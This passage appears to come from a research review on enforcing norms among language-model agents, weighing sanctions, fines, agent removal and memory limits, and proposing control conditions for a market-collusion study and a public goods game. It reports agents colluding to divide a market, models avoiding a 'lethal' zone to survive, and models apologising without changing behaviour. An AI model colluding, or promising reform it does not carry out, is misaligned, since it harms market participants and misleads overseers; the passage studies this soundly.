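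The objection is strongest against methods that rely on an agent's internal structure. For example, the program that revised the ring-road fines needs the drivers' budgets, and a language model may not have anything like a stable budget. The objection is weaker against enforcement in general, since Noriega and colleagues already assumed that a system doesn't control its agents' motives or internal decisions, and the compliance condition requires only that an agent behave as though it were comparing expected payoffs. But an operator has to test whether a language model behaves this way, and may have to test it again whenever the model or its prompt changes.

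Anagnou and Salge suggest looking for something an agent acts as if it cares about, which they call a stake. Some stakes come from the prompt, such as an instruction to maximise profit. Others come from training and may surprise the designer. They cite a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which the prompt told agents that they would die if their energy fell below zero, but did not tell them to value survival. Several models, including GPT-4o, still often abandoned tasks that required crossing a lethal zone. A sanction might therefore deter an agent even if the designer assigned it no value, and a fine might fail because the agent treats it as irrelevant.

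The effect of a sanction also depends on what the agent remembers. A fine changes a reinforcement learner's stored estimates, so the effect can last. The language models in these experiments learn mostly from their prompts, and, as Bădică and colleagues point out, a fact in a prompt does not permanently change the model. The agents in the reporting study and the public goods game saw only their last five rounds. By round 8, an agent sanctioned in round 2 could no longer see that round, although the enforcer's records would still list it as a repeat offender. The firms in the market study saw 30 rounds and could write notes to themselves, so a fine could influence them for longer.

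### The sanction, the wording or the removal

Violations in a system can fall for reasons other than deterrence. Agents may respond to the wording of the rule rather than to the threatened loss, or the worst offenders may be gone without any agent having changed its behavior.

Removing agents can greatly lower a group's violation rate even if the remaining agents don't change their behavior. Suppose 16 agents violate a norm in 80% of rounds and another 16 do so in 10%, for an average of 45%. If a mechanism removes 12 agents from the first group and two from the second, the average among the remaining 18 falls to 26%. The scores in the reporting study measure how well a mechanism chooses whom to remove, not whether the remaining agents became more careful. Those agents had little to learn from, because they saw a list of removed agents but not who had reported them or why.

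The market study partly separates the effect of a prohibition's wording from the effect of enforcement. A general prohibition without enforcement had little effect, and suspensions were too rare (12 in 90 runs) to explain the improvement under sanctions. But the study can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices that came with them. The public goods game can't make either distinction, because the researchers didn't assign agents to groups with and without sanctions.

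A better test would follow *Punish and Voice*, which compared punishment alone, a message alone and the two together in a public goods game with people. The market study would need two more conditions. In one, firms would receive the same notices each round, including the advice to diversify, but pay no fines. In the other, firms would pay the fines as unexplained deductions from their profits. If the notices alone reduced collusion as much as the full system, the operator could stop collecting fines. If the unexplained deductions did not reduce collusion, the firms had probably failed to work out what caused them.

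The researchers could measure the effect of removal by replacing each removed agent with a fresh copy of the same model, given the same instructions. The mix of agents would then stay the same, so any lasting fall in violations would have to come from changes in behaviour.

As a further test, Anagnou and Salge propose removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another to see whether the behaviour persists. In the market, this would mean stopping the fines halfway through a run. If the firms went back to dividing the market, the fines had been restraining them, but if they kept competing, the notices or habit might be enough. Anagnou and Salge also warn that a language model may apologise and promise to do better without changing what it does, so the researchers should judge the firms by the quantities they produce, not by their notes.
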